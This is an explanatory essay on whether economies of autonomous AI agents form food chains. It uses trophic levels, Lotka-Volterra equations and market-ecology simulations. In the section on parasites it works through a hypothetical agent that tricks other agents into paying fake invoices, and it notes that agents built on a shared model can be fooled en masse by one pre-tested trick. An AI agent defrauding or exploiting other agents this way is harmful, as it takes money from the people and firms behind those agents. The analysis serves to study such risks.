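# Trophic Structure in Economies of Autonomous AI Agents

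## Basic terms: food chains and agent economies

Trophic structure describes which organisms in a community make their own food, which eat those producers, and which eat other consumers. By 2000 researchers had applied the idea to financial markets, with money in place of food. It may also apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or money with little human direction.

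The trading program JaredFromSubway ran for years on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger on which anyone can trade. It made money by buying just before other people's orders and selling just after them, which left those people with a worse price. On 20 June 2026 another operator, who had baited the program with 66 counterfeit tokens, drained about $7.5 million from it, according to *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, an analysis by the security firm Blockaid. Money had passed from traders to the program and then to the thief, as food energy passes along a food chain. Would AI agents that earn, spend and compete form such chains in general, or was this a quirk of one unusual market? Answering that requires some terms from ecology.

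### Relations between living things

Producers, mostly plants and algae, make food from sunlight and simple chemicals. Consumers eat producers or other consumers. An organism's trophic level is its position in the food chain: grass is at level 1, a deer that eats only plants is at level 2, and a wolf that eats only deer is at level 3. Most animals eat more than one thing, so real food chains connect to form food webs, and many trophic levels are fractional.

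Ecologists also classify pairs of species by the sign of the effect each has on the other. The relation is exploitation if one species gains and the other loses (+/−), mutualism if both gain (+/+), as bees and flowering plants do, and competition if each harms the other (−/−). A community matrix is a table of these effects for a whole community.

Exploitation takes several forms. *Parasites in food webs* (2008) distinguishes predators, which kill several prey in their lives, from parasites, which feed on a single host during a life stage. *A food web including parasites for kelp forests* (2021), a catalogue of feeding relations off the Californian coast, uses a finer scheme by the ecologists Lafferty and Kuris, which sorts consumers by how many victims they take, whether the victim has to die, and whether the harm grows with the number of attackers. A typical parasite takes one host and leaves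 it alive, but does more harm when other parasites attack the same host. A pathogen multiplies inside the host, so one infection does as much harm as ten. Grazers and "micropredators" such as mosquitoes feed on many victims and don't need to kill any of them.

In an economy, the share of capital taken from each victim matters more than the number of victims. Predation is exploitation that takes much or all of a victim's capital in one encounter. Parasitism repeatedly takes a small share while the victim stays in business. By these definitions, JaredFromSubway was a parasite that eventually became prey, although Lafferty and Kuris would presumably have to call it a micropredator, since it took a little from each of tens of thousands of trades. The border is not sharp, and a fraud that takes a fifth of a firm's reserves once a year could count as either. The distinction still matters because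 a parasite's future income depends on its victims staying solvent, while a predator can ruin one victim and still do well if it can find another.

Scrounging, a related habit, means living off what others have found or made without doing any of that work. The finder or maker may lose a lot or almost nothing.

### From species to strategies

The translation into money is older than AI agents. In Farmer's *Market force, ecology and evolution* (2000) a trading strategy takes the place of a species, the capital behind it takes the place of population, and profit does the work of food. The accounting fits on one line:

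Δc = a·g + γ

Here c is the capital behind a strategy, g is its profit in the last period, and a is the rate at which profit turns into new capital. That rate can exceed 1, because a good record attracts outside investors. The last term, γ, is money that arrives for reasons unrelated to profit. Apart from the market maker, who stands ready to buy and sell, Farmer's traders tend to lose money as a group, so without dividends or a positive γ their capital runs down to nothing. Someone has to bring in money from outside, such as a firm that trades to reduce a risk or a household that sells shares to pay for something. These outsiders correspond to plants in a food chain. The general term is basal source, which means a source of income or resources that depends on no other actor in the network under study. Basal sources are therefore at level 1.

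*The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2008) explains why capital should count as population. A successful strategy accumulates capital, and more capital gives it more influence on prices and therefore on everyone else's returns. The signs of the interactions between species carry over too. In Farmer's model, two traders with the same strategy always compete, each lowering the other's profit. In this sense, if a firm sends a thousand copies of one trading agent after the same opportunity, the copies compete with one another.

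The signs can change, however. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2020) calculates a community matrix for a simulated market with three strategies. When value investors, who buy what looks cheap, held 55% of the wealth instead of 34%, the relations between pairs of strategies shifted. So whether a strategy is a "predator" depends on which other strategies are in the market and how much wealth each one holds.

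A population of AI agents can be measured in different ways. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts running systems. The population grows when new agents are deployed or existing ones join it, and shrinks when agents exhaust their compute budgets, lose access to resources, or are shut down. A controller and its subagents count as one agent if they act as one system, and a copy of a model's weights on a disk is not counted until it runs. The number of agents can be a poor guide to how much capital they hold, since one agent may control a large account while ten thousand others share an empty one. These counts also do not show whether such populations evolve through inheritance and selection.

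| In ecology | In an agent economy |
|---|---|
| Population | Capital behind a strategy, or the number of running copies |
| Food | Income |
| Producer | A customer or owner who brings in money from outside |
| Birth | Deployment of a new agent, or recruitment of an existing one |
| Death | Shutdown, an exhausted budget or lost access |
| Predator | An agent that empties an account in one attack |
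| Parasite | An agent that skims a little from each transaction |
| Mutualist | An agent that sells something worth more to the buyer than its price |
| Competitor | An agent that bids for the same customer |

In a forest, energy flows in one direction, from leaf to deer to wolf. An agent economy has two flows, physical inputs and money, which run in opposite directions. A power company supplies a data centre, which supplies a model developer, which supplies the agent's operator, who serves a customer. The customer's money travels back along the same chain. The power company is therefore at level 1 and the customer at level 5 in a chart of physical inputs, and their positions are reversed in a chart of income. Both charts are correct, but a level is meaningful only if the reader knows which flow it follows.

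The income chart is the natural choice for describing exploitation, because exploiters take money. An actor's trophic level is then one plus the average level of its income sources, weighted by each source's share of its income. The line of physical inputs is better called a dependency chain, a sequence in which each actor needs the one before it in order to work, whether or not any of them exploits another.

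### The agent economy in late 2026

An agent economy is a set of AI agents that buy, sell, compete and exchange information with one another and with people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call it a "sandbox economy" and describe it by its origin and the permeability of its boundary with the human economy. People may build an agent economy on purpose, perhaps for safe experiments, or it may emerge as a by-product of many firms adopting agents. The boundary is permeable to the extent that events on either side affect the other. If an agent economy is both emergent and fully permeable, its agents are in practice taking part in the ordinary economy, and Tomašev and colleagues think the present course leads roughly there.

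The boundary affects whom exploitation harms. An agent that learns to cheat other agents inside a sealed sandbox harms nobody outside it, but the same behaviour in a permeable economy defrauds people. A completely sealed sandbox would be useless, so Tomašev and colleagues consider partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents. They also point out that no single actor controls permeability, because it results from many people's choices, and that changing it would take coordination.

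The payment systems built so far lean towards the permeable end. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, lists four standards. Google's AP2 verifies that a user authorised an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets an AI assistant buy from a merchant inside a conversation. MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, handles payments between machines for services such as model use. The most widely adopted is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025.

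With x402, a program requests a resource from a server, and the server replies with a price. The program repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation attached, and an intermediary called the facilitator checks the signature and records the transfer on a blockchain. The developer loads the agent's wallet beforehand, and no person approves the individual purchase. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value settled in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. Agents therefore have no separate currency here, and what one takes from another is effectively dollars.

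Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* (2026), a summary of research Visa commissioned, separates two kinds of purchase. In one, an agent books a flight or manages a subscription for a person, at ordinary prices and over the usual card networks. In the other, one piece of software pays another a tiny sum for data or computing. Of the four standards, only x402 leaves a full public record, so the measurements below cover the tiny payments and omit most of the purchases agents make for people.

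These payments are numerous. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, cites figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis on x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. The running total was only about 1,500 in the middle of 2025, but it had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% were for less than ten cents. Visa put x402's total at $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions up to April 2026, after removing known test payments and wash trades (trades people make with themselves to inflate volume). MPP had handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks. Visa also describes the average payment on both systems as a fraction of a cent, but its own x402 totals work out to about 14 cents per transaction.

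Little of this appears to be AI agents buying things. Hodge started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains since May 2025, then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This removed about half the money, leaving $25.62 million. A script on a timer leaves the same trace as an agent, so Hodge could only estimate a range for the agents' share, using two tests. The loose test accepted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. Of the remaining money, 0.6% passed the strict test and 7.5% passed the loose one, or roughly $150,000 and $1.9 million over sixteen months. Hodge estimates that agents move $5,000 to $11,000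 a month, which is about what the strict test implies.

That may be too low. An agent that buys the same forecast from the same seller every morning at the same price would fail both tests, and Hodge concedes that many agents may work that way. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, the economy would be very small, and the larger published figures have worse problems. Bitquery, a blockchain data firm, counted $2.59 billion moved in August 2026 by the payment method x402 uses. Some 90% of those dollars were on Arbitrum, a blockchain with under 2% of the payments, and the data don't distinguish an agent's purchase from a deposit to a trading venue or a transfer between blockchains. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, from a16z crypto, an investor in the field, compares three figures for one 30-day period: $24 million reported, $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million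 after an analyst filtered out wash trades.

Growth is not steady either. *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reported in September that x402 volume had fallen 93% during the year. The Chainalysis count does not contradict this, because it is cumulative and cannot fall.

Marketplaces for agents exist in rudimentary form. Sellers list services with a price per call, and a public registry lets people declare which agents are theirs, though most participants have not done so. Demand has changed from season to season. By Hodge's breakdown, demand in late 2025 was largely speculation on new tokens, along with a burst of payments to one AI-analysis service. A single payment contract dominated the first half of 2026, and AI services came back in the middle of the year through a router that handles agents' payments.

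Chainalysis's figures on repeat deposits are more informative about trophic structure than its totals. About 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from about 71% a year earlier, which Grigera Naón takes as a sign that developers are funding continuing work. This money is γ in Farmer's equation. These agents get their money mainly from their principals, the people or firms that they act for and that keep their profits, so principals are the basal source. A tall food web would need agents that earn enough from other agents to sustain themselves, but the public payment record contains very little such income.

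### Where the analogy is weakest

Unlike a deer killed by a wolf, an agent that has been robbed can often recover, because its principal can refill its wallet. The principal can also keep a loss-making agent running for years because it is useful in some other way, or switch off a profitable one on a whim. Income and survival are therefore much more loosely connected for agents than food and survival are for animals. Agents also have designers, which wild animals do not. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) stress that commercial pressures shape which agents firms build and sell, and that where such an economy ends up is a design choice.

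Law is the other large difference. Hadfield and Koh argue that voluntary trade presupposes property, contract and agency law, and that these rules depend on courts being able to identify the parties. People and companies can be identified through existing systems, but AI agents still lack equivalent registration. It is also unclear how far an owner should answer for what an agent did on a vague instruction to go and make money. If courts can find the owner, exploitation carries a legal risk that no parasite in a kelp forest faces. The ecological comparison probably fits better when courts cannot find the owner, which may help explain why the bot and its thief met on a blockchain.

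The most serious weakness of the comparison is that eating nearly always harms the eaten, while most trade leaves both sides better off. An agent that pays a cent for a forecast worth two has gained, and so has the seller. Yet in an income chart, the line from buyer to seller looks the same as the line from victim to thief, and the honest seller and the thief are placed at the same level. An agent's height in the chart therefore cannot establish exploitation. That also requires knowing whether each side gained or lost, which means finding out what each would have earned without the other.

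## How trophic levels are calculated in a market

The formula for a trophic level comes from the study of food webs:

Tᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Tⱼ

Here Tᵢ is the level of actor i, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of i's income that comes from actor j. In ecology, Aᵢⱼ is the share of species j in the diet of species i. The sum runs over every actor j that pays i. Basal sources have level 1 by convention, and for every other actor the shares add up to 1.

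### A worked example

Suppose a small market for forecasts has four kinds of actor. Buyers bring in money from outside, so their level is 1. Service agents make forecasts and sell them only to buyers, so their level is 1 + 1 = 2. Copiers repackage those forecasts. They get half their income from buyers and half from careless service agents that buy back their own work, so their level is 1 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 2) = 2.5. Bait agents sell worthless files that look like forecasts. They get 80% of their income from copiers and 20% from service agents, so their level is 1 + (0.8 × 2.5) + (0.2 × 2) = 3.4.

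Now suppose the bait agents start buying real forecasts to make their fakes more convincing, and these purchases come to 20% of the service agents' income. Money can now travel in a loop. The levels of service agents (S), copiers (C) and bait agents (B) depend on one another, so they have to be solved together:

S = 1 + (0.8 × 1) + 0.2B

C = 1 + (0.5 × 1) + 0.5S

B = 1 + 0.8C + 0.2S

The solution is about 2.55 for service agents, 2.77 for copiers and 3.73 for bait agents. An actor's level, minus one, is the average number of payments a dollar takes to get from a buyer to that actor, if dollars mix evenly in each account. Some dollars now go round the loop before they arrive, so all three levels have risen, even though copiers and bait agents earn from the same customers as before.

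| | No loop | Service agents earn 20% from bait agents | Service agents earn 100% from bait agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Service agents | 2 | 2.55 | 8 |
| Copiers | 2.5 | 2.77 | 5.5 |
| Bait agents | 3.4 | 3.73 | 7 |

In the last column, service agents sell only to bait agents and have the highest trophic level, above the agents that cheat them. The levels can still be calculated because copiers get half their income from buyers, and that money eventually reaches everyone. If copiers lost those buyers too, no money would enter the market, and the equations would have no solution because they would require service agents to be 2.8 levels above themselves.

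### When the formula works

*The Origin of Motif Families in Food Webs* (2016) states the two conditions for every actor to have a level. The network must have at least one basal source, and every actor must be reachable from one. The network can contain loops as long as both conditions hold. Real food webs always meet them, because every food chain starts with a producer.

Economic data often fail the first condition. *How directed is a directed network?* (MacKay, Johnson and Sansom, 2020) examined trade between industries in the United States and Saudi Arabia in 2015. In both countries, every industry bought from and sold to every other, so there were no basal sources and the standard formula could not assign levels. The paper proposed a different calculation, which chooses levels so that the rise along each link is as close to one level as possible. The remaining deviation, called incoherence,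 ranges from 0 for perfect layers to 1 for no overall direction. It was 0.08 for the food web of a Scottish estuary, 0.46 for Saudi industry and 0.63 for American industry.

This method always produces levels, but they may be uninformative. For example, in a closed loop where each actor pays the next the same amount, every actor gets the same level and the incoherence is 1. The levels also don't measure distance from outside money, so the standard formula is more useful for finding out who ultimately pays for an agent's income.

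MacKay and colleagues found another awkward property of the standard formula when they calculated levels in two supply networks, first following goods and then payments. In a straight chain, switching from goods to payments would reverse the levels, but in these networks it changed them in less orderly ways. A chart of physical inputs therefore cannot simply be reversed to show income.

### Who feeds on whom when everyone trades at one price

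In the forecast market, each payment has a payer and a recipient. A stock market is harder to chart because a trader's profit depends on how everyone's orders move the price. The trader on the other side of a trade may not be the one whose behaviour made it profitable.

Farmer addressed this in *Market force, ecology and evolution*, which circulated in drafts from 1994 and appeared in a journal in 2002. In his model, buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down by an amount that depends only on the net order. The average profit of a strategy then splits into separate contributions, one from each strategy in the market, plus a term for dividends and outside news. The contribution of strategy i to the profit of strategy j is proportional to

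Gᵢⱼ = σᵢσⱼ [ρᵢⱼ(1) − ρᵢⱼ(0)]

The σ terms measure how much each strategy's holdings vary. ρᵢⱼ(1) is the correlation between i's holdings now and j's holdings one step earlier, while ρᵢⱼ(0) is the correlation between their holdings at the same moment. So j profits from i by buying before i buys, and loses by buying at the same time as i. Farmer proposed drawing an arrow between each pair of strategies to show which gains more from the other, and leaving out the weakest links. He called the result a trophic web.

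Trend followers, who buy what has recently risen, show how one strategy can feed on another. When simple value investors dominate Farmer's market model, a price that rises tends to fall slightly and then rise again by a smaller amount. A trend follower with the right delay can profit from that second rise. It does well with little capital, but as its capital grows, its own orders move the price against it. Its return per dollar falls linearly as capital increases, while its total profit rises to a peak and then declines. Farmer calls the capital at that peak the strategy's carrying capacity.

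This is a case of density dependence, meaning that a strategy's returns change as it or its rivals become more common. The number of independent owners using the strategy also matters. One trader who stops at the most profitable size removes about half of a simple price pattern. By Farmer's profit equation, ten traders who each maximise their own profit leave one eleventh of the pattern, and together earn about a third of what one trader would have earned alone. (The paper gives the fraction left by N traders as 1/N, which doesn't fit its own result for one trader; the equation gives 1/(N + 1).) One owner with ten copies of an agent could avoid this loss by limiting their combined capital, but ten rival owners would have to trust one another to do the same. *Agentic Trading* (2026), on trading agents built from language models, describes a similar danger in which success attracts imitators,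 who can make the original strategy unprofitable.

### Trophic levels in a simulated market

Farmer's tidy split into pairs depends on his price rule. Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, replaced it with a price at which total demand equals the fixed supply of shares. Their simulated market has one stock, which pays a fluctuating dividend, and one bond, which pays 1% a year. Three strategies divide their wealth between the two:

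- Value investors estimate what the stock is worth from past dividends, and hold more of it when the price is below that estimate. Their borrowing limit is eight times that of the other two strategies.
- Trend followers buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling.
- Noise traders stand for amateurs who trade mostly because they need cash or have some to invest. They use the value investors' estimate multiplied by a random error, which takes about six years to shrink by half.

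Each time step is roughly a day. The strategies place their orders, the price settles, and each strategy's wealth changes in line with its return:

W(t + 1) = [1 + fπ(t)] W(t)

W is wealth, π is the return, and f is the reinvestment rate, which corresponds to a in Farmer's equation for capital. Normally f is 1, so profits stay in the strategy.

Scholl and colleagues measured how much each strategy gains from the others by removing the others one at a time. For example, they compared trend followers' average return in the full market with their return when value investors had no wealth and everyone else's wealth was unchanged. If trend followers did worse without value investors, the difference counted as income from value investors. Otherwise, that income counted as zero. The published formula gives a difference in returns, which must be divided by the strategy's total gains from all the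 others to get a diet share.

At the point where all three strategies earned the same return, noise traders were at level 1, value investors at level 2 and trend followers at level 3. Taken literally, these levels mean that value investors gained only from noise traders and trend followers gained only from value investors. Both relationships are plausible. Noise traders push the price away from the stock's worth, and value investors profit when it returns. The value investors' trading also creates patterns that trend followers can exploit.

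The order depended on how wealth was divided among the strategies. With 5% of wealth in noise trading, 15% in value investing and 80% in trend following, value investors still fed on noise traders and trend followers on value investors, but noise traders now fed on trend followers, whose trading made prices swing. This formed a loop, so the trophic levels were undefined. In the long run, the market spent most of its time either in the 1-2-3 order or in a region with such loops.

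That failure arose partly because the removal test attributes income only to the three strategies, even though the stock's dividends and the bond's interest bring money into this market from outside. If dividends had been included as a basal source, as buyers are in the forecast market, the levels could have stayed finite even with the loop.

### The community matrix

Removing a strategy shows how much the others depend on it. A community matrix instead shows what happens if a strategy becomes slightly larger. Each entry is the change in one strategy's return for a small change in the wealth of another:

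Gᵢⱼ = ∂πᵢ/∂wⱼ

where πᵢ is the average return of strategy i and wⱼ is the share of total wealth in strategy j. The signs classify a pair of strategies in the same way as a pair of species. The table gives the results for two markets. At equilibrium, noise traders hold 43% of wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. In the other market the shares are 26%, 55% and 19%.

| Whose return changes | More noise trading | More value investing | More trend following |
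|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders, at equilibrium | −0.89% | +0.89% | +0.82% |
| Value investors, at equilibrium | +26.6% | −10.6% | +22.4% |
| Trend followers, at equilibrium | +11.1% | +15.2% | −19.3% |
| Noise traders, 55% value investing | −0.46% | +0.40% | +0.36% |
| Value investors, 55% value investing | +8.94% | −0.77% | −1.89% |
| Trend followers, 55% value investing | +6.81% | +6.87% | −9.65% |

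Each entry is a slope, so +26.6% means that if noise traders' share of wealth rose by one percentage point, value investors' return would rise by about 0.27 points. The negative numbers on each diagonal show crowding, which is far worse for trend followers (−19.3% at equilibrium) than for noise traders (−0.89%).

At equilibrium, every effect of one strategy on another is positive. All three pairs are therefore mutualists by this measure, although the removal test puts the same strategies at levels 1, 2 and 3. Scholl and colleagues explain that almost nothing is left to exploit at equilibrium, so any strategy that grows beyond its equilibrium size causes mispricing from which the other two can profit.

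The two measures disagree because one considers the removal of all value investors and the other a small increase in value investing. Noise traders are at level 1, so they would do no worse if value investors disappeared, yet a little more value investing raises their return. These can both be true if the first value investors reduce noise traders' returns and later ones partly offset that loss. The trophic formula also leaves out what an actor's source loses, so a market can have a 1-2-3 ranking even when a small increase in any actor's size benefits all the others.

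In the market with 55% value investing, one relation changes sign. Trend followers still gain when value investing grows (+6.87%), but value investors now lose when trend following grows (−1.89%), so trend followers prey on value investors. The strategies follow the same rules in both markets, so classifying an agent as an exploiter from its code alone could be a mistake, at least when the agent makes money through prices.

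Farmer derived the standard predator-prey population equations from his pairwise profits by treating the effects between strategies as roughly constant. In the later model, these effects change so much with wealth that Scholl and colleagues consider the equations a poor approximation for it.

### How slowly the market settles

As profits move wealth towards better strategies, the simulated market moves, on average, towards equilibrium. There, all three strategies earn 2.05% a year, practically the same as the 2% from buying the stock and keeping it. But when Scholl and colleagues ran the market for 200 simulated years from many different starting distributions of wealth, the strategies' shares of wealth often ended more than 20% away from equilibrium.

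Luck is the main obstacle. Raising the reinvestment rate from 0.1 to 3 sped up the approach only slightly, and at a rate of 5 one of the funds nearly always went bankrupt. More erratic noise traders slowed the approach noticeably because they made a better strategy harder to distinguish.

A small advantage in skill can take centuries to distinguish from luck. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. If one strategy's annual ratio exceeds another's by ΔS, detecting the difference at s standard deviations takes about (s/ΔS)² years. At two standard deviations, a difference of 0.1 takes about 400 years to detect. Farmer's 2002 estimate was years to decades, because he considered strategies with a clearer advantage. A strategy with a ratio of 1 can be distinguished from random trading in about four years. Even then, capital takes time to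 accumulate, and a fund that earns 25% a year needs about ten years to grow tenfold.

By the same formula, a bot with an annual ratio of 10 would need about two weeks to show that its returns aren't just luck. The 200-year runs are therefore weak evidence of how quickly an economy of fast agents would settle. They do show that a strategy can survive for a very long time without being any good if its advantage or disadvantage is small compared with the random variation in its returns.

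### Wealth and market instability

Scholl and colleagues also asked whether the distribution of wealth explains when prices become volatile. They took one 200-year run that began at equilibrium, with 50,397 daily observations, and fitted this equation:

volatility = 107 × (trend followers' wealth) − 68 × (value investors' wealth) + 2.4 × (noise traders' wealth)

The equation accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility, and a similar one accounted for 33% of the variation in mispricing, the gap between a stock's price and its worth. The worst bursts of volatility came when value investors had suddenly lost money while trend followers were rich.

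The signs make sense because value investors push prices back towards the stock's worth, while trend followers push them further in the direction they are already moving. The 79% is less impressive than it looks because the equation describes the same run that supplied the data. One day's wealth is also nearly the same as the next day's, so the 50,397 observations contain far less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. Scholl and colleagues report no test of whether the equation predicts a new run or a real market.

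### How far the model can be trusted

The paper calls its model a toy model. The three strategies never change, and no new ones can enter. The one exception is a supplementary experiment, in which adding a fourth strategy that sizes its bets for long-term growth made the market less stable. Three strategies give a neat 1-2-3 ranking, but it isn't obvious that thirty would.

Discussing the work at the Bank of Canada, Jim MacGee asked in *Discussion* (2021) what stops somebody from entering with a new strategy to exploit mispricing if the distribution of wealth makes it predictable. Developing one might cost too much, but the model doesn't include that cost. MacGee also objected that people look ahead and change their rules when conditions change, which animals mostly don't. This applies to AI agents too, because their owners can rewrite them overnight, so a matrix measured this month may not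 describe the market next month.

More realistic models exist but are unfinished. *Towards Evology* (Vié, Scholl and Kleinnijenhuis, 2022) presented a model fitted to data on American mutual funds. A sequel (Vié and Farmer, 2023) added index funds, households and 21 stocks with real company accounts. The model reproduced several known features of stock prices, such as occasional extreme moves. But share prices ran into the thousands, probably because all the money in the market was invested in only 21 stocks, and random trading by households had too much influence.

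Direct tests on real markets are rare because researchers seldom have data that identify both sides of each trade. In a 2021 talk at the Bank of Canada, Farmer still called market ecology a hypothesis and noted that regulators hold the data needed to test it. A few studies have taken the first step of sorting traders into types. *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity* (2011) grouped investors in Nokia shares between 1998 and 2003 by whether they bought and sold on the same days. *Ecology of trading strategies in a forex market* (Sueshige, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) classified currency traders by how they responded to past price changes. *Quantitative statistical analysis of order-splitting behaviour of individual trading accounts* (2023) used nine years of data on Japanese trading accounts to separate traders who break large orders into small pieces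 from the rest, but left the two groups' roles in the market's ecology to later work.

Better records could show who traded with whom, and for AI agents that pay one another directly, they would be enough to calculate income shares. But the removal test requires knowing what each strategy would have earned if another had been absent, which no ledger records. Researchers can find this out in a simulation by removing every value investor and running the market again, but they can't do that on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The closest equivalent in a real market is the sudden exit of a large bot. Comparing its victims' losses and its rivals' profits before and after it goes offline gives a rough version of the test, unless another bot quickly takes its place.

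## When predators and parasites can survive

A rival will replace a bot that has gone offline only if the work still pays. For animals, ecologists approach that question with two equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out independently in the 1920s:

dN/dt = rN − αNP

dP/dt = εαNP − μP

N is the number of prey, P is the number of predators and t is time, so the left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two populations change. Prey multiply at rate r when nothing eats them. Each predator catches αN prey per unit of time, where α is the attack rate. Each catch adds ε new predators, where ε is the conversion efficiency. Predators die at rate μ, which is in effect their running cost.

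The second equation is the same as dP/dt = P(εαN − μ), so predators increase only if

εαN > μ

In words, conversion efficiency times attack rate times prey density must exceed running cost. Ecologists call this an invasion condition because it determines whether a few newcomers can establish themselves. As predators multiply, they eat prey until N falls to μ/(εα), where births only just replace deaths. (In the full equations the two populations usually overshoot and cycle around this point, with the predators' peak a quarter of a cycle after the prey's.)

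The break-even number of prey doesn't depend on r, the prey's growth rate. If prey breed faster, the long-run result is more predators and, on average, no more prey. If predators become cheaper to run, fewer prey remain. These results rest on crude assumptions, such as that predators never get full and prey never compete with one another, but they still give reason to doubt that a market can escape its parasites just by growing faster.

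### A parasite that costs $5 a day

For an AI agent, ε is the money from one success, αN the number of successes per day, and μ the daily running cost. Suppose a parasitic agent costs $5 a day to run and gets $20 each time it tricks another agent into paying a fake invoice. If 0.1% of its attempts succeed, each attempt earns 2 cents on average, and the parasite needs 250 attempts a day to break even. If better vetting cuts the success rate to 0.001%, it needs 25,000 attempts a day.

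That is a hundredfold increase, but software may easily send 25,000 messages a day. A cost per probe is harder to overcome. If each probe costs a tenth of a cent, the first parasite needs 264 a day instead of 250. The second parasite's probes are each worth only a fiftieth of a cent, so it loses money on every probe, however many it sends.

Cheap search makes each victim cost less to find and lets an agent reach more victims in a day. Cheap copying doesn't make a losing parasite profitable, because a thousand copies lose a thousand times as much. It does let a profitable parasite spread quickly, and it lets an operator try many variants and keep whichever one makes money. But the copies compete for the same victims, as copies of a trading strategy compete for the same trades.

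Shared weaknesses change a parasite's earnings most. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) points out that agents built on the same model may interpret the same message alike, which links decisions that would otherwise be separate. Suppose there are 10,000 potential victims and each successful attack earns $20. If each probe has an independent 0.1% chance of success, a thousand probes earn about $20. If the victims are identical and one trick in a thousand fools them all, the parasite can try about a thousand tricks on one victim, or on its own copy of the model, and then use the one that works on all 10,000. An untested trick has the same 0.1% average success rate in both cases, but the second parasite makes $200,000. A single patch would then stop it everywhere, so shared weaknesses probably favour large, sudden thefts over small, steady ones.

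The success rate also falls as exploiters multiply. Powell (2018), in *An agent-based approach to food web assembly*, simulated predators that cannot tell which individual prey are vulnerable to them. In the simplest case, half of all newborn prey are vulnerable. Predators remove these first, so a growing share of attacks fails until more vulnerable prey are born. A failed attack also leaves the predator too tired to hunt for a while, and it may die before it recovers. Below a certain success rate, a type of prey is therefore not worth attacking. Powell found that predators lose this restraint if they recover almost instantly, because they then have no reason to avoid prey that many others are already hunting. An agent that loses almost nothing when a probe fails is in the same position.

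### How long a chain can get

If a parasite can live off a market, a second parasite might live off the first. Let R be the income of level 1 and e the transfer efficiency, the fraction of one level's income that the next level can capture. Level 2 then receives eR, level 3 receives e²R, and level n receives eⁿ⁻¹R. If a level needs at least m to survive, the top level must satisfy eⁿ⁻¹R ≥ m. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

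n ≤ 1 + ln(R/m) / ln(1/e)

If R is $1,000,000 a day and m is $1,000, an efficiency of 10% allows four levels and 50% allows ten. The table also shows a minimum of $5, which is enough to run just one of the parasites described above.

| Transfer efficiency | Levels if the minimum is $1,000 a day | Levels if the minimum is $5 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3 | 4 |
| 10% | 4 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 18 |
| 90% | 66 | 116 |

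At 10% efficiency, a market ten times richer supports only one more trophic level. Efficiency matters far more than the market's wealth, and in nature it is low. *Global change in the trophic functioning of marine food webs* reports values from 4.2% to 15.8% per level in different marine ecosystems. *An analytical solution to ecosystem-based FMSY using trophic transfer efficiency* gives averages for open-sea fisheries that fall towards the top of the food chain: 11.1% from plankton to small fish, 8.5% from small fish to the larger fish that eat them, and 7.6% from those to predators such as sharks.

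Animals burn most of what they eat, whereas stealing money doesn't use any of it up. But an exploiter has to pay for computing, and it can usually reach only part of its victim's income, which limits how long a chain of exploitation can be. A parasite by definition takes a small share, so its e is low. An exploiter that captures 90% of its victim's income will probably put the victim out of business, and the levels above would then lose their supply. Long chains would need victims with profit margins so large that they could lose most of their income every day and stay in business. Fee records from blockchain bots can help show whether any such victims exist.

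### What limits real food chains

*Effects of water temperature on freshwater macroinvertebrates* traces the idea that energy limits the length of food chains to the ecologists Lindeman, Hutchinson and MacArthur. The review also describes a theory that warm water shortens chains because animals need more energy to stay alive in it, so lower levels use more of the available energy themselves. Real chains are short. *Impacts of Intensive Logging on the Trophic Organisation of Ant Communities* cites lengths of 2.70 to 4.35 levels for a range of ecosystems. The formula predicts roughly these lengths, but it is much worse at explaining why one place has longer chains than another.

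*Productivity, Disturbance and Ecosystem Size Have No Influence on Food Chain Length* (Warfe, Jardine and colleagues, 2013) reviews earlier studies, only some of which found longer food chains in more productive ecosystems. In a study of 25 temperate lakes, larger lakes had longer chains, but more productive ones did not. A meta-analysis of 13 field studies found that chain length had an average correlation of 0.50 with productivity, 0.60 with ecosystem size and −0.28 with disturbance. Warfe and colleagues then measured chains at 66 river and floodplain sites in northern Australia and found no detectable effect of any of the three factors.

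Warfe and colleagues suggest that fish are the reason. In the wet season, predatory fish swim between sites that are isolated for the rest of the year, so a poor waterhole can have a top predator that fed somewhere else. An agent that moves between marketplaces could likewise earn its income elsewhere, and a small market might then have more levels than its own income would support. The Australian result is limited, though, because the study used nutrients in the water as a stand-in for productivity and checked only that each river catchment had enough sites to detect a correlation of 0.60. It could easily have missed an effect as weak as the −0.28 for disturbance.

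Other findings fit poorly with a simple energy limit. In the logging study, chains of ants and their prey were about 0.2 levels longer in logged forest, although disturbance is supposed to shorten them. *A Mechanism of Food‐Web Complexity Emergence Under Multiple Environmental Drivers* simulated food webs and found that average chain length rose and fell irregularly as size, productivity and disturbance varied together. Parasites don't reliably add a level either. When *Parasites alter food-web topology of a subarctic lake food web* added them to a chart of who eats whom, the longest chain in open water grew from three species to four, while the longest on the lake bed shrank from six to five.

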